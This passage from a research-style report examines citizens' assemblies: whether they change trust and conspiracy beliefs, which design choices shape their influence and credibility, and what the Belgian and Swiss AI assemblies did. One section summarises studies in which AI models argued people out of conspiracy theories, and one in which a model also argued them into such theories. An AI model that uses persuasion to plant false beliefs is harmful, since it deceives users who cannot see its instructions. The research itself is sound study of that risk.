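Even the firm result on trust depends on how one treats the people who declined. A lottery makes the invited and uninvited groups similar, but the people who attend may differ from both. The safest method is to compare everyone invited, including those who refused, with everyone not invited. Suppose one invitee in five attends, and the invited group as a whole ends up two points more trusting than the rest. If the invitation alone did nothing, the attenders must have gained ten points on average. Comparing attenders directly with the control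 group would count any extra trust they already had as an effect of the day, unless the researchers had measured it beforehand. The doorstep visits help because they brought in people who would have thrown the letter away. They also make it harder to assume that the invitation did nothing, since a visit from a stranger offering to arrange childcare may itself improve someone's opinion of politics.

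The MPs were not a random sample either. At least two from the same district had to ask for a constituency day, so the participants met politicians who wanted to listen to them. A participant who came to think better of those MPs was probably right, but she had less reason to think better of politicians in general, and the day produced no decision by which she could check. The organisers report that trust rose most among people who had started with little interest or trust in politics, and that four months later many participants had acted on their intention to become more active. The activity is more reassuring than the rise in trust, because people who write to their MP or join a campaign are monitoring politicians as well as trusting them.

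Seeing MPs from several parties contradict one another in person may matter because conspiracy theories often treat the powerful as a single group with a single plan, but this is a guess. The organisers invite MPs from "all democratic parties", and Innovation in Politics Institute's *Hello Bundestag (Hallo Bundestag)* lists no politician from the far-right AfD, which rejects citizens' assemblies outright, among those taking part. An AfD voter could take the party's absence as a sign that the other parties had arranged the day among themselves.

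### Populists and climate sceptics in Gelderland

Kristof Jacobs surveyed members of the Gelderland assembly on the morning and evening of one day to measure populist attitudes, which overlap with elite distrust. Members rated six statements from 1 to 5, and Jacobs counted those who averaged 3.5 or more as populists. In the morning, 35% of respondents met that threshold, so people with populist attitudes do sometimes attend citizens' assemblies.

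By evening, the populists' scores had fallen by 0.144 points relative to everyone else's. The average over all respondents fell by only 0.035, so the populists must have dropped by about 0.13 while the others hardly moved. That drop is less than one step on one of the six statements. The relative fall remained in Jacobs's main model, which covered 105 people and also adjusted for climate scepticism, age, gender and education.

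Jacobs tested whether deliberation had caused the drop. He asked members whether they had had ample chance to speak, whether the discussions were respectful, and whether they had changed their minds, and he searched their written comments for complaints that organisers had pressured them. Neither their answers nor their comments explained why the populists' views softened, but nearly everyone was satisfied, so there was little variation between members that could have explained it. Jacobs suggests that simply being at an assembly signals to people that politicians take them seriously, which contradicts the populist view of politicians however the discussions go.

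Some of the drop may also have happened without the assembly. People's answers vary from hour to hour, so some members who scored just above 3.5 in the morning would have scored lower by evening even after a day at home. Jacobs checked for this and found that the three highest scorers had stayed the same or gone up slightly. But three people are too few to rule it out, and the members just above the cut-off are the most likely to fall back below it. Measuring how much of the 0.13 drop the assembly caused would require a control group.

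Members who doubted that human activity is the main cause of climate change, however, ended the day more populist, whether or not they had begun it as populists. *Have a little faith in deliberation?* attributes this to the outcome they could expect, since the assembly took human-made warming as given and any recommendation would go against them. The sceptics rated the discussions and the organisers no worse than other members did, which suggests that good facilitation would not have helped.

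The remit in Gelderland was reasonable, but it still hardened the views of people who disagreed, so using an assembly to correct false beliefs could backfire. An assembly on frontier AI might start from the premise that the risks are real and bar members from asking whether companies exaggerate them. Members who suspect exaggeration would then be in the same position as the Gelderland sceptics, but with a better case. Jacobs also expects that a government could undo any gain by ignoring the assembly's report.

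### Lisbon and Austria

Lisbon's city government fills its assembly by lot, which let researchers treat the draw as a natural experiment. *The Effects of Participating in Government-Led Citizens’ Assemblies* reports on two editions of the assembly, each with two full days of deliberation. Participants learned more about the issue, considered it more important, and became more convinced that those in power respond to people like them. They did not become more confident in their own ability to take part in politics, or more aware of how hard collective decisions are.

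The evidence on trust is weaker. An earlier version of the research, *The Effects of Participatory Democracy on Political Attitudes*, found no evidence that the gains spread to trust in institutions. The later version finds an increase, but only in exploratory analysis, which goes beyond a study's main hypotheses. Testing enough extra outcomes will turn up some changes that are due to chance. The German result on trust is firmer, perhaps because people there spent much of the day talking to politicians and so had a direct reason to revise their opinion of them.

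*The Good Council* (Disslbacher, Haselmayer and colleagues, 2025) reports an Austrian experiment that dealt with self-selection more thoroughly. It surveyed the members of an assembly on the distribution and taxation of wealth, volunteers who had not won a seat, and a sample of the population. The first two groups had both volunteered, so a difference between them afterwards is an effect of the assembly. A difference between the volunteers and the population shows what kind of people volunteer.

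Disslbacher and colleagues found that members learned a good deal about wealth. But even before the assembly met, the volunteers were more politically engaged than other Austrians and more in favour of redistribution. Without the middle group, it would have been easy to mistake opinions that members already held for effects of the assembly. The assembly also had no formal link to an institution that could act on its proposals, which limited its effect beyond its members.

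In all three kinds of event, participants come away knowing more or feeling more able to influence what happens. The findings on trust are less consistent, and only the German study is relevant to conspiracy theories.

### Do conspiracy believers accept the invitation?

An assembly cannot change the minds of people who throw away the invitation, and a letter from the government offering a stranger a seat is easy to misread. Mehr Demokratie's *When citizens took a seat at the table* describes Armin Amrhein, one of 160 people who joined a German assembly on democracy in 2019. He wondered whether someone was trying to trick him, and believed the invitation only after searching for it online. Someone who already believed that the government stages such events might instead find a page that supports that belief.

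There is little direct evidence on whether people who believe in conspiracies come to assemblies. The populists in Gelderland came, but many populists don't believe in a secret plot, and someone who thinks politicians ignore ordinary people may welcome an assembly. A person who thinks politicians secretly control the event has no reason to give up four Saturdays for it. *Representative Personalities?* (Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues, 2024) invited Austrians to an assembly and found that under the usual rules the participants were unrepresentative in their locus of control, meaning how far people think that they, and not outside forces, determine what happens to them. Quotas on age, sex and education would not correct this. If people who feel at the mercy of outside forces stay away, assemblies will miss many of those most open to the idea that someone else is secretly in control.

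Suspicion can also grow inside an assembly, as it did among South Australia's nuclear jurors over the choice of witnesses. Their complaint was specific enough for the organisers to answer, but someone convinced that the whole assembly is a sham would see any answer as part of the sham. Publishing the draw, the witness list and the reasons for each change as they happen therefore helps mostly with the larger number of people who are merely unsure. The German organisers' doorstep visits are probably the best available way to reach people convinced it is a sham, though they cost far more than a letter.

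### What changes a conspiracy belief

Psychologists have tried to correct conspiracy beliefs directly, mostly with little success. Meta-analyses find that corrections have reliable but modest effects, which often shrink or vanish among committed believers. The best results so far come from conversations with AI models.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 2,193 American adults to find out why these conversations work. Each participant described a conspiracy theory that they found convincing and gave their reasons. An AI model condensed this into a single statement, and the participant rated from 0 to 100 how sure they were that it was true. The average rating was about 81. Participants then discussed the theory with a model instructed to argue against it, and rated the statement again. The experimenters changed one feature of the conversation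 at a time to see whether it still worked.

| Version of the conversation | Experiment | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Full dialogue | 1 | 10.9 |
| Model aims to inform, not persuade | 1 | 11.6 |
| Model's replies are half as long | 1 | 13.8 |
| Participants know that the model will try to persuade them | 1 | 9.1 |
| Participants expect a debate | 1 | 11.9 |
| Model uses no evidence or reasoned argument | 1 | 3.8 |
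| Full dialogue | 2 | 14.6 |
| One message tailored to the participant's reasons | 2 | 11.8 |
| Dialogue about something else, such as cats and dogs | 2 | 1.4 |

The experiments could detect only fairly large differences, so the small gaps between most of these versions mean little. The effect clearly shrank only when the model had to persuade without facts or arguments. Most of it then disappeared, even though the model told more stories and appealed more to empathy. The model didn't need to be friendly, write at length or appear neutral.

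The effect also held among people who might seem hard to persuade. Belief fell by 10.7 points more than in the control group among participants with low trust in AI, and by 7.3 points more among those whose friends and family mostly shared the theory. Even so, most participants kept their belief. Of those in the second experiment who began above the midpoint of the scale, 23% ended below it after a full dialogue, compared with 1.5% of the control group.

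Costello and colleagues think people could do as well as the models if they had comparable evidence to hand, but a human debunker can't know enough about every theory someone might bring up. An assembly's task is easier because it deals with one subject. An assembly on data centres would need witnesses who could answer claims on that subject, and the organisers could collect those claims from members before choosing whom to invite.

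Members would have to voice their suspicions for this to work. The usual briefing pack is the same for everyone, and some evidence suggests that general information does little. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested AI dialogues in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The dialogues lowered belief in the participants' own theories by about 7 points compared with a chat about something else. A list of the known facts lowered it by only about 1 point. The single tailored message in the other study was no more interactive than a fact sheet, but it answered the reasons the reader had given and retained roughly four-fifths of the effect of a full dialogue.

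So after two days of expert presentations, a believer may have heard nothing about the detail that convinced her. Facilitators would come closer to what worked if they asked each table which claims people had heard and passed these to the witnesses. The German constituency days try to do something similar, with trained staff who check participants' and MPs' claims during the event where possible.

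Conspiracy theories about AI are fairly new, which may make them easier to shift. *Does deliberation decrease belief in conspiracies?*, a 2022 article, gives a qualified yes, but it uses "deliberation" to mean thinking a claim over alone, not discussing it in a group. In an experiment with well-known theories, more thought made no difference. With obscure ones, it made people's judgments more accurate, but only if they already leaned strongly for or against conspiracy theories in general.

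Correcting one theory does not reliably protect people against the next. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, the police found a gunman on his property. Participants who had discussed the first event with the model had about half the odds of believing that the truth about the second would stay hidden from most people. A similar follow-up to the Kirk experiment, about an attack on a Mormon church in Michigan, found no difference, though participants who had talked with the model scored 3.3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs a month later, a small effect. People can also give up a theory without coming to trust the authorities. The dialogues raised trust in the official account of Kirk's killing by 5 points but had no measurable effect on trust in the official account of the attempt on Trump, perhaps because no clear one existed yet. For people with good reason to distrust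 officials, it is better to lose a false belief without trusting officials more.

Someone with bad intentions can also choose facts that persuade people. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes four studies in which people named a theory they were unsure about and a model argued for or against it. Both kinds of argument were persuasive, and the researchers afterwards had the model correct every false claim it had made. Users therefore rely on the honesty of whoever instructs the model, and they cannot see those instructions. Assembly members can ask who picked the witnesses, demand others, and hear experts contradict each other. This difference matters most for theories about AI, because the chatbot would be made by the companies that people suspect. Participants with little trust in AI still changed their minds, but distrusting AI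 is much milder than believing that its makers are hiding a plan.

### How many assemblies would it take?

Any effect that assemblies have on their members is limited to very few people. The United States has roughly 270 million adults. Seating 1% of them would take 18,000 assemblies of 150 people, about 25 times the 733 deliberative processes the OECD has counted worldwide.

Germany has held more citizens' assemblies than any other country, according to the Robert Bosch Stiftung, and a count cited by Settles puts the total at about 300. It held more than 50 in a single recent year. At 50 a year, 18,000 assemblies would take 360 years. Berlin's climate assembly, one of the cheaper ones, cost €4,500 per member. At that price, the 2.7 million seats would cost about €12 billion. At the French convention's price, they would cost about €80 billion.

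Even if all 2.7 million members believed in a conspiracy theory about AI, and the assembly worked as well as the AI dialogues, lowering each member's belief by 13 points out of 100, the average among all American adults would fall by only 0.13 points. The German project, which is large by current standards, plans at least 50 more constituency days between 2026 and 2028, for about 1,250 people.

AI dialogues are far easier to scale, since one model can hold many conversations at once and the experiments took participants under about 20 minutes. But those participants had signed up for paid online studies. Offering a free conversation to the whole country would again raise the problem of who accepts, because committed believers have little reason to start a chat meant to change their minds.

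### Reaching everyone else

To reduce conspiracy belief across a whole country, assemblies must influence people who only hear about them. *Democratic innovation*, published by IWM, a research institute in Vienna, argues that organisers inform the wider debate and weaken false claims on the subject by publishing the evidence an assembly hears.

There is little evidence that deliberation reduces conspiracy belief or distrust of elites. Saude (2025) ran a survey experiment in five European countries and found that reading about a climate assembly made little difference to most people, though it slightly affected their sense of having a voice. The effects were larger among some of the more sceptical groups, particularly on whether they felt represented. The opposite happened in Gelderland, where sceptics who took part became more hostile. The measures and countries differ, but a plausible reason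 for the contrast is that sceptics who read about an assembly can imagine that it includes people like them, while those who attend find out what its remit allows.

People may also feel better represented without giving up a false belief, just as the greater acceptance Germann and colleagues found did not mean more people had changed their minds about the policy.

The Bertelsmann Stiftung, another German foundation, says that an assembly remains a "black box" for many people because its members work in a protected space away from the public debate. It recommends letting anyone contribute online while the assembly is meeting. The AI experiments suggest how to use those contributions to address conspiracy beliefs. Instead of publishing the briefing pack, which would amount to giving the country a fact sheet, the organisers could collect the suspicions people send in, have the members put the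 most common ones to witnesses from both sides, and publish each answer next to the claim it addresses, including any claim that turns out to be true.

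## Which design choices decide whether an assembly is influential and believed?

Designers of an assembly make many choices, including whether to publish answers to the public's suspicions. Some choices affect its influence, meaning whether the authorities act on its report. Others affect its credibility, meaning whether outsiders trust it and accept decisions that follow its advice. An assembly can have one without the other. The French climate convention, for example, changed policy and still looked like a failure. Researchers have studied influence mostly through case studies and interviews, and credibility mostly through survey experiments.

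Organisers may have less control over an assembly's influence than they would like. *Cherry-picking participation* (Font, Smith and colleagues, 2018) examined what happened to proposals from mini-publics and other forms of public participation. According to Pfeffer and Newig (2025), in *Political embedding of climate assemblies*, the strongest predictors of success were the political context and the proposals themselves. This and similar research suggests that authorities favour proposals that match their existing positions, cost little and are useful to them as written.

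### Commissioner

Pfeffer and Newig argue that designers should work out what is stopping a government from acting, and use that to decide who commissions the assembly, who takes part and how much publicity it gets. They imagine four situations in climate policy, each with a different obstacle.

| Why the government does not act | Who should call the assembly | Whom to involve | Does wide publicity help? |
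|---|---|---|---|
| It fears a public backlash | The responsible ministry | Groups that might mobilise against the policy | Unclear |
| Interest groups it works with disagree | The responsible ministry | Those interest groups | Not needed |
| The coalition parties are deadlocked | Several ministries together, or a body above them | Politicians from the parties in dispute | Unclear |
| It is not interested | The opposition, citizens or an automatic legal trigger | Matters less | Essential |

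If a Green climate minister alone calls an assembly to end a dispute within a coalition, the conservative partners will probably treat its report as one more Green proposal. Roughly this happened to Austria's climate assembly. But the prediction comes from a thought experiment by Pfeffer, who also studied the Austrian assembly, so the match is not an independent test.

People who distrust those in power usually have the last row in mind, and it is the hardest to arrange. A government that doesn't want to act is unlikely to call an assembly that will tell it to. Civil society groups can call one, but the government can ignore it. Such groups may also be no bolder than governments. Pfeffer and Newig cite research showing that climate assemblies run by civil society presented their subject much as a parliament-commissioned one did, perhaps because their organisers feared seeming too radical.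 Pfeffer and Newig suggest letting citizens or a parliamentary minority demand an assembly, or having the law require one when, for example, a government misses its own targets. Even then, they expect a hostile government to ignore the result unless public pressure, a referendum or formal powers back it up.

The choice of commissioner seems to matter less for credibility, at least among public bodies. *Public trust in advisory mini-publics* (Himmelroos, Jäske and Setälä, 2025) tested this with a real citizens' jury of 33 Finns, who met online for three days in April 2021 to comment on the government's climate plan. Two months later, 2,992 people took a survey, most of them after reading about the jury. The text randomly included or left out that university researchers had run the jury for the environment ministry, how the organisers had selected the members, that the members had questioned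 experts, and what the jury had recommended on one subject. Mentioning the university researchers made no measurable difference to trust in the jury, although about 80% of Finns trust universities.

In *Catching the 'Deliberative Wave'?*, Goldberg and Bächtiger (2022) asked 2,039 Germans to choose between pairs of hypothetical citizens' forums whose features varied at random. Respondents preferred forums started by the government to those started by a non-governmental organisation. The experiment did not include forums started by a company.

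### Remit

For a 2024 article on agenda-setting, Pfeffer interviewed experts on climate assemblies and turned their answers into ten principles. The main trade-off is that a narrow remit makes authorities more likely to use the recommendations, while an open one leaves room for ideas that challenge current policy. The best-known cases fit the experts' opinion. South Korea's panel had to choose whether to finish two reactors, and the cabinet acted on its answer within days. Officials doubted Climate Assembly UK's conclusions because its remit was so broad. The experts' opinion also fits Font and colleagues' finding that authorities tend to drop expensive and unwelcome proposals, which an open question invites.

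A narrow remit lets the commissioner keep awkward questions out, which is a drawback for people who distrust the commissioner. The Finnish and German experiments did not vary how narrow the question was, so they do not measure how much this damages an assembly's credibility.

The subject did make a difference in Germany. Respondents liked forums on climate change and foreign aid more than forums on refugees, and they liked forums on cryptocurrency least. Goldberg and Bächtiger had expected people to welcome forums on technical questions that politicians had neglected. They suggest that respondents may have doubted whether ordinary citizens were qualified to discuss them. Of the four subjects, cryptocurrency is closest to testing frontier AI models, so an assembly on AI testing might start with less credibility than one on emissions.

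### Invitation and quotas

Organisers can change who volunteers by rewriting a few lines of the invitation. In August 2023 the Austrian statistics office invited 14,999 people to one-day assemblies on the lessons of the pandemic, one in each of the nine states. Bechtold and colleagues sent each person one of three letters at random. The usual letter asked for people's ideas and solutions. Another asked about their experiences and problems, and a third stressed that views differ and that people who are seldom heard should have a voice.

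The third letter raised acceptances by about 17% compared with the usual one, so if five people in a hundred accepted the usual letter, about six would accept this one. It also brought in more people who felt less in control of their lives, which closed roughly a quarter of the gap on that trait between assembly members and the public. Other organisers could easily copy the letter, since it costs nothing extra. But the study is an unfinished draft, and its claim that the letter put off people with less education is unreliable, because the analysis seems to confuse the letter's effect with graduates' greater willingness to accept any invitation.

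Even with a good letter, an assembly will not match the public exactly, and *Mini publics lack of representativeness and legitimacy beliefs* measures how much outsiders mind. In late 2022, Micha Germann, who led the earlier Irish experiment on basic income, presented 1,308 new respondents with the same policy. Parliament always decided against the respondent's wishes, either alone or on the advice of an assembly. Some respondents read that the assembly closely mirrored the population. Others read that university graduates, or people who initially disagreed with the respondent, were overrepresented by 5 or 20 percentage points. The table shows the gains over parliament deciding alone, on scales from 0 to 1.

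| Assembly described to respondents | Fairness of the process | Acceptance of the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrored the population | +0.17 | +0.17 |
| 5 points too many graduates | +0.09 | +0.05 |
| 20 points too many graduates | +0.07 | +0.05 |
| 5 points too many opponents of the respondent's view | +0.08 | +0.08 |
| 20 points too many opponents of the respondent's view | −0.01 | −0.01 |

A gain of 0.17 is large, about 60% of a standard deviation. A five-point bias removed at least half of it, and a 20-point bias in opinions removed all of it. Graduates objected to too many graduates about as much as other people did, so respondents were not simply asking for more people like themselves.

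If 55% of a country supports a policy, support among 100 people drawn perfectly at random will differ from that figure by five points or more about a third of the time, so five points is a demanding standard. Quotas on age, sex and education do not reliably prevent such gaps, because they do little to balance opinions. Germann therefore recommends larger assemblies and quotas based on opinions about the subject, though organisers still seldom use opinion quotas.

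The Finnish experiment seems to contradict this. Telling readers that the jury represented the population as well as possible by region, age, gender and education did not raise their overall trust in it. It did make them slightly more likely to think that the jury could represent diverse views and would influence decisions. But Himmelroos and colleagues tested four pieces of information against six measures of trust, and about one such result in 24 comparisons would be expected by chance.

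Both studies can be right, because they compared different things. Germann compared a balanced assembly with visibly unbalanced ones and gave respondents the exact figures. The Finnish readers either learned that the jury was balanced or learned nothing about its balance. People may assume that an official jury is reasonably balanced until they hear otherwise. If so, an assembly gains little by advertising good quotas but can lose most of its credibility if people learn that its quotas are bad.

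The respondents also had different things at stake. Germann's respondents had just lost, and in some versions the bias favoured the side that had beaten them, so they had good reason to look for faults in the process. The Finns who read a recommendation learned that the jury wanted cheaper climate-friendly food and no artificial price rises, which few people would resent. Researchers could test this by describing the same assembly as balanced, as skewed or without any details, and pairing each description with a welcome and an unwelcome recommendation.

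Biases can also stay hidden for years. The Irish assembly of 2016–18 had too many educated and middle-class members, but Germann notes that the Irish media hardly discussed this. An assembly on frontier AI could not count on so little scrutiny, because a company facing a costly rule could afford to investigate the members' backgrounds and opinions.

### Witnesses, facilitation and the vote

Telling outsiders about an assembly's witnesses has had small and mixed effects. In Finland, readers who learned that the jury had received balanced information and questioned seven experts trusted it no more than other readers did. In an American study that Himmelroos and colleagues cite, people thought less of a citizens' panel after learning that it had heard advocates for and against the proposal. In five survey experiments in the United States and Germany, Pfeffer and two colleagues found that respondents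 considered an assembly a little more credible and persuasive when they read that scientists from many disciplines had informed it, or that it was impartial. Information about the assembly also helped stop opponents of the policy from losing trust in it. The effects were at most 0.16 standard deviations.

The choice of witnesses may matter more for influence. Pfeffer and Newig expect that groups able to block a policy will find it harder to attack an assembly that has heard them, and the conduct of both camps in South Korea supports this. A group that stays away can also lobby ministers in private afterwards, so organisers have reason to press reluctant companies to give evidence in public.

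There is little evidence on facilitation beyond practitioners' advice. DemocracyNext and others recommend professional facilitators and small groups that change during the event, and members usually say they value both. But none of these experiments varied the quality of facilitation to see whether outsiders noticed. The best argument for paying for good facilitation comes from South Australia, where the losing side could cite the jurors' red dots as a sign of intimidation.

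The rule that a recommendation needs 75 to 80% support also comes from practitioners' advice, though Goldberg and Bächtiger's respondents preferred forums whose recommendations had a clear majority of about 71% to those with a narrow one of about 52%. A high threshold hides members' disagreements, so an organiser could instead publish the vote on every proposal, including those that failed.

A large majority inside an assembly is also weak evidence of what the public will do. In 2004 the members of British Columbia's assembly on electoral reform voted 146 to 7 for a new voting system, and 42% of voters rejected it in a referendum the next year.

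### Advice, binding power or a referendum

Most Germans in Goldberg and Bächtiger's experiment wanted citizens' forums to give advice. When comparing forums, respondents were about 2.5 percentage points less likely to choose one that could make binding decisions than one that only made recommendations to elected officials. This effect was modest compared with the advantage of about 6.5 points for a forum that reached the conclusion a respondent already favoured.

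People who were disaffected with politics reacted differently. Goldberg and Bächtiger studied four such groups: people who were dissatisfied with democracy, people who felt ignored by politicians, people with populist attitudes, and people who wanted efficient government and thought the present system corrupt. All four were more open than other people to binding decisions and to forums without politicians, but they were mostly indifferent to such powers. Dissatisfied people rated the forums slightly lower than other respondents did (4.16 against 4.36 out of 7), as did those who felt ignored, while populists rated them slightly higher than non-populists. So giving an assembly on frontier AI binding power would put off some of the people who still trust politicians, without clearly winning over those who don't.

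A referendum avoids this choice by leaving the decision to voters. Ireland's Constitutional Convention of 2012–14 combined 66 citizens chosen by lot with 33 politicians. In 2013, 79% of its members backed same-sex marriage, and in 2015, 62% of voters approved it. The Citizens' Assembly that followed had no politicians. In 2017, 64% of its members favoured allowing abortion without restriction as to reasons. A parliamentary committee then recommended limiting this to the first 12 weeks of pregnancy, and in 2018, 66% of voters voted to repeal the constitutional ban.

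Irish politicians had to hold these referendums, because only a referendum can change the country's constitution, but they chose to call the assemblies. According to Pfeffer, many of them already thought the law had to change but feared their voters, and a representative group of citizens could share the blame. This matches the first row of Pfeffer and Newig's table. The Irish cases are therefore good evidence that an assembly can help politicians do something they are afraid to do, but weak evidence that it can influence politicians who oppose a change.

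The referendums gave the results an authority that the assemblies lacked. Everyone bound by the decision could vote on it, which meets much of Lafont's objection to following people one did not choose. The referendums also made the results hard to reverse, whereas Japan's next government could drop its zero-nuclear goal without consulting the public.

British Columbia's citizens' assembly proposed a voting system in which people rank candidates. In a May 2005 referendum, the proposal won 57.7% of the vote and a majority in 77 of the 79 districts, but it failed because the government had set the bar at 60%. It would have passed under the simple majority that Ireland uses. Support fell to 39% in a second referendum in 2009. The assembly had disbanded in 2004, so it could not answer objections in either campaign, although some former members did.

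In a study of British Columbia's 2005 vote, summarised by Himmelroos and colleagues, voters with populist attitudes trusted the assembly more if they thought it included people like them. Other voters were more likely to follow its recommendation if they thought its members had become experts. Organisers may need to persuade voters of both, although describing the members as experts could make them seem less like ordinary people.

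Whoever writes the referendum question also has power over the result. In March 2024 Irish voters rejected two constitutional changes that followed from a later assembly on gender equality. The government had written both texts, and on support for family carers it had proposed a weaker duty on the state than the members wanted. Voters had no way to choose the assembly's version. Bechtold and colleagues nevertheless treat the rejected texts as the assembly's own, and link the defeat to the prime minister's resignation soon afterwards.

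### The reply and the publicity

Pfeffer and Newig judge that a commitment to reply to the recommendations would probably help in any political situation, but the climate cases suggest that a reply alone achieves little. In Berlin, a Green minister firmly promised that the government would either follow the recommendations or explain why not. The government did reply, but the assembly changed almost nothing. A duty to reply mainly helps outsiders, because it gives journalists and opposition parties a written explanation to examine.

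Credibility depended on adoption in the Belgian experiment on transport, which did not test whether a reply helps.

Whether publicity increases an assembly's influence depends on what is stopping the government from acting. An assembly that aims to embarrass an inactive government needs a large audience. If the government fears a backlash, publicity could win people over or provoke opposition from people who would otherwise have taken no interest. In a coalition dispute, an audience can push the parties to settle, but it also makes giving way more humiliating. Pfeffer and Newig point out that news coverage tends to follow conflict, so organisers cannot count on it being favourable.

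The Finnish experiment is the best guide to what organisers should publicise. The only information that raised overall trust in the jury was an extract from its recommendations, with the jury's reasons. Average trust on a 0 to 10 scale was about 5.6 among people who read the extract and 5.2 among those who did not. This gain was about a sixth of a standard deviation, roughly the size of Pfeffer's largest effect. Himmelroos and colleagues' own figures imply that it accounts for less than 1% of the variation in trust, because trust varied far more between people than the extract changed it. They nevertheless call the effect very large and say that it accounts for over half of the variation.

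Trust also rose among people who were sceptical of ambitious climate policy, and the extract may have reassured them that the jury did not want to raise food prices. But the analysis did not show that they responded more strongly than other people. The researchers also chose a government proposal that the jury had accepted, though the jury had criticised others, so we can't tell whether reading an unwelcome recommendation would have raised or lowered trust.

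### What the money buys

Spending had no simple link to influence in the six climate assemblies that Pfeffer's team studied. France spent about €30,000 per member and Austria €20,000, yet only France's assembly had much effect. Scotland spent nearly three times as much per member as the United Kingdom, and neither assembly had any effect. President Macron's promise, which cost nothing, probably mattered more than the French budget.

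Goldberg and Bächtiger's respondents preferred forums of about 500 people to smaller ones, and a forum's size mattered to them about as much as whether they agreed with its conclusion. But larger forums cost more. Expanding an assembly from 150 to 500 members would add nearly €1.6 million at Berlin's cost of €4,500 per member. An organiser with less money could hold a shorter event, such as a deliberative poll, but its members would have less time to learn.

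Several of the choices with the best evidence are cheap. Organizers can rewrite the invitation at no extra cost, add one question to the sign-up form about volunteers' opinions on the subject, and print the members' reasons next to each recommendation, which adds a few pages. A small assembly with balanced opinions would probably be easier to defend than a large one whose organizers never asked volunteers for their opinions.

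## What have public deliberations on AI done so far, and did it matter who paid?

Since 2023, groups of ordinary people in several countries have deliberated on AI. Governments, universities and non-profits convened some of them, and AI companies paid for others. Most discussed everyday uses, such as chatbots, medical software and the AI tools a county government buys.

### Belgium: more trust in AI, the same trust in government

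When Belgium held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU in the first half of 2024, its foreign ministry asked 60 Belgians, chosen by lot, how AI should develop in Europe. They met for three weekends between February and April. The organisers asked for a "vision" instead of recommendations because they expected technical advice to go out of date quickly.

*A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), from the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU, reports that the members approved nine key messages almost unanimously. They wanted AI to help workers without replacing them, the EU to invest in its own AI, and humans to stay involved in what AI systems do. They also thought that a few companies, mostly outside Europe, had too much power over AI's direction, and that such monopolies could endanger democracy.

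Members answered the same questionnaire at the start and end. The table shows some of their average answers on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Statement or question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| I trust AI | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| The development of AI worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| AI is a threat to employment | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Trust in politics in general | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Trust in the Belgian federal government | 2.9 | 3.0 |
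| Trust in the European institutions | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Citizens drawn by lot can develop a vision on complex issues | 3.8 | 4.4 |

Members came to trust the technology much more, but their trust in the institutions that regulate it hardly changed. In a group of 60, changes of 0.1 or 0.2 are too small to be meaningful. The published questions did not cover trust in AI companies. Members also rated the threat to employment at only 1.5 out of 5, yet they warned in their report of lost pay, rising unemployment and less money for social security. Perhaps they thought governments could prevent this, but the questionnaire didn't cover that.

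The panel had no control group, and the rise in trust in AI may be partly due to the choice of speakers. Petit and Oleart (2026), who observed the sessions, report in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* that the organisers were concerned that members had been very critical of AI early on, and changed the experts for the last weekend to "re-balance" this. Most of the 40 or more experts came from universities, consulting and business, and none came from trade unions or digital rights groups. When a member pointed out that speakers on military AI often mentioned Ukraine but not Israel's use of AI against Palestinians, a moderator moved on before the member had finished. An expert later briefly acknowledged the point.

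Petit and Oleart call the panel "citizenwashing", meaning that an authority pretends to act for a representative group of citizens while ruling out any real use of their views. They add that the members' conclusions largely repeated existing EU policy, calling for private investment and low taxes and saying little about social or environmental harm. This second criticism is exaggerated, since the members devoted one of their nine messages to the environment, suggested a tax on robots to pay for retraining, and criticised the large AI companies more sharply than most governments do. The evidence about how the organisers ran the panel is much stronger.

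The panel could not have influenced the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, because negotiators had agreed on it in December 2023, before the members first met. *Citizens' panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics*, the organisers' announcement on Press Club Brussels, acknowledged that some distance remained between the citizens' concerns and the Act. The foreign ministry promised to pass the members' work to politicians as inspiration for the EU's priorities for 2024 to 2029. Few other Belgians probably heard of the panel, since hardly any journalists accepted the organisers' invitations.

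### Switzerland: a university asks about its own subject

In November 2025 the AI Center of EPFL, a federal technical university in Lausanne, held an assembly for French-speaking Switzerland with the University of Geneva. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers sent a letter and a questionnaire about AI to 7,000 people chosen at random. Of these, 734 replied and 177 were willing to give up four days. The organisers drew 40 members from the volunteers, with targets for age, sex, education and political orientation. They did not also balance the assembly by how people felt about AI, although they already had this information from the questionnaire.

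The organisers counted 20 proposals from the members, although the English version of the report lists only 19. The members asked for a federal office for AI, an independent body to audit it, and a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. They also wanted a label certifying that a human had made a work, and a right for authors to refuse to let AI use their work.

Another proposal called for lasting public funding of AI research at institutions such as EPFL. The AI Center had helped to pay for the assembly, along with the foundation Stiftung Mercator Schweiz. Its professor Marcel Salathé introduced members to AI on the first day and spoke again on the second. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and there is no sign that anyone pushed them towards the proposal. But if a company had taught the members about AI and they had then recommended giving it more money,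 critics would have dismissed the result at once. EPFL escaped this partly because people trust universities. In the survey before the assembly, 57% of respondents trusted universities and research institutes to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 42% for the Swiss authorities, 10% for technology companies and less than 2% for social media companies.

No public authority commissioned the assembly, so none had to respond to its proposals. Two members of the national parliament spoke to the participants on the first day, and the organisers describe the proposals as a basis for further discussion.

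Like the Belgians, the Swiss members ended up with a more favourable view of AI. By contrast, the people recruited for Britain's "GM Nation?" debate became more wary of GM food as they learned about it. One possible reason is that most people already use AI and find it helpful. In the Swiss survey, 87% had tried at least one AI tool and 62% were satisfied with those they had used. Shoppers in 2003 had no comparable experience of GM crops. The source of the information may also matter. The British recruits spent two weeks researching the subject themselves, whereas the Belgian and Swiss members learned mainly from speakers chosen by the organisers.

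### Ireland and Australia: AI in health care

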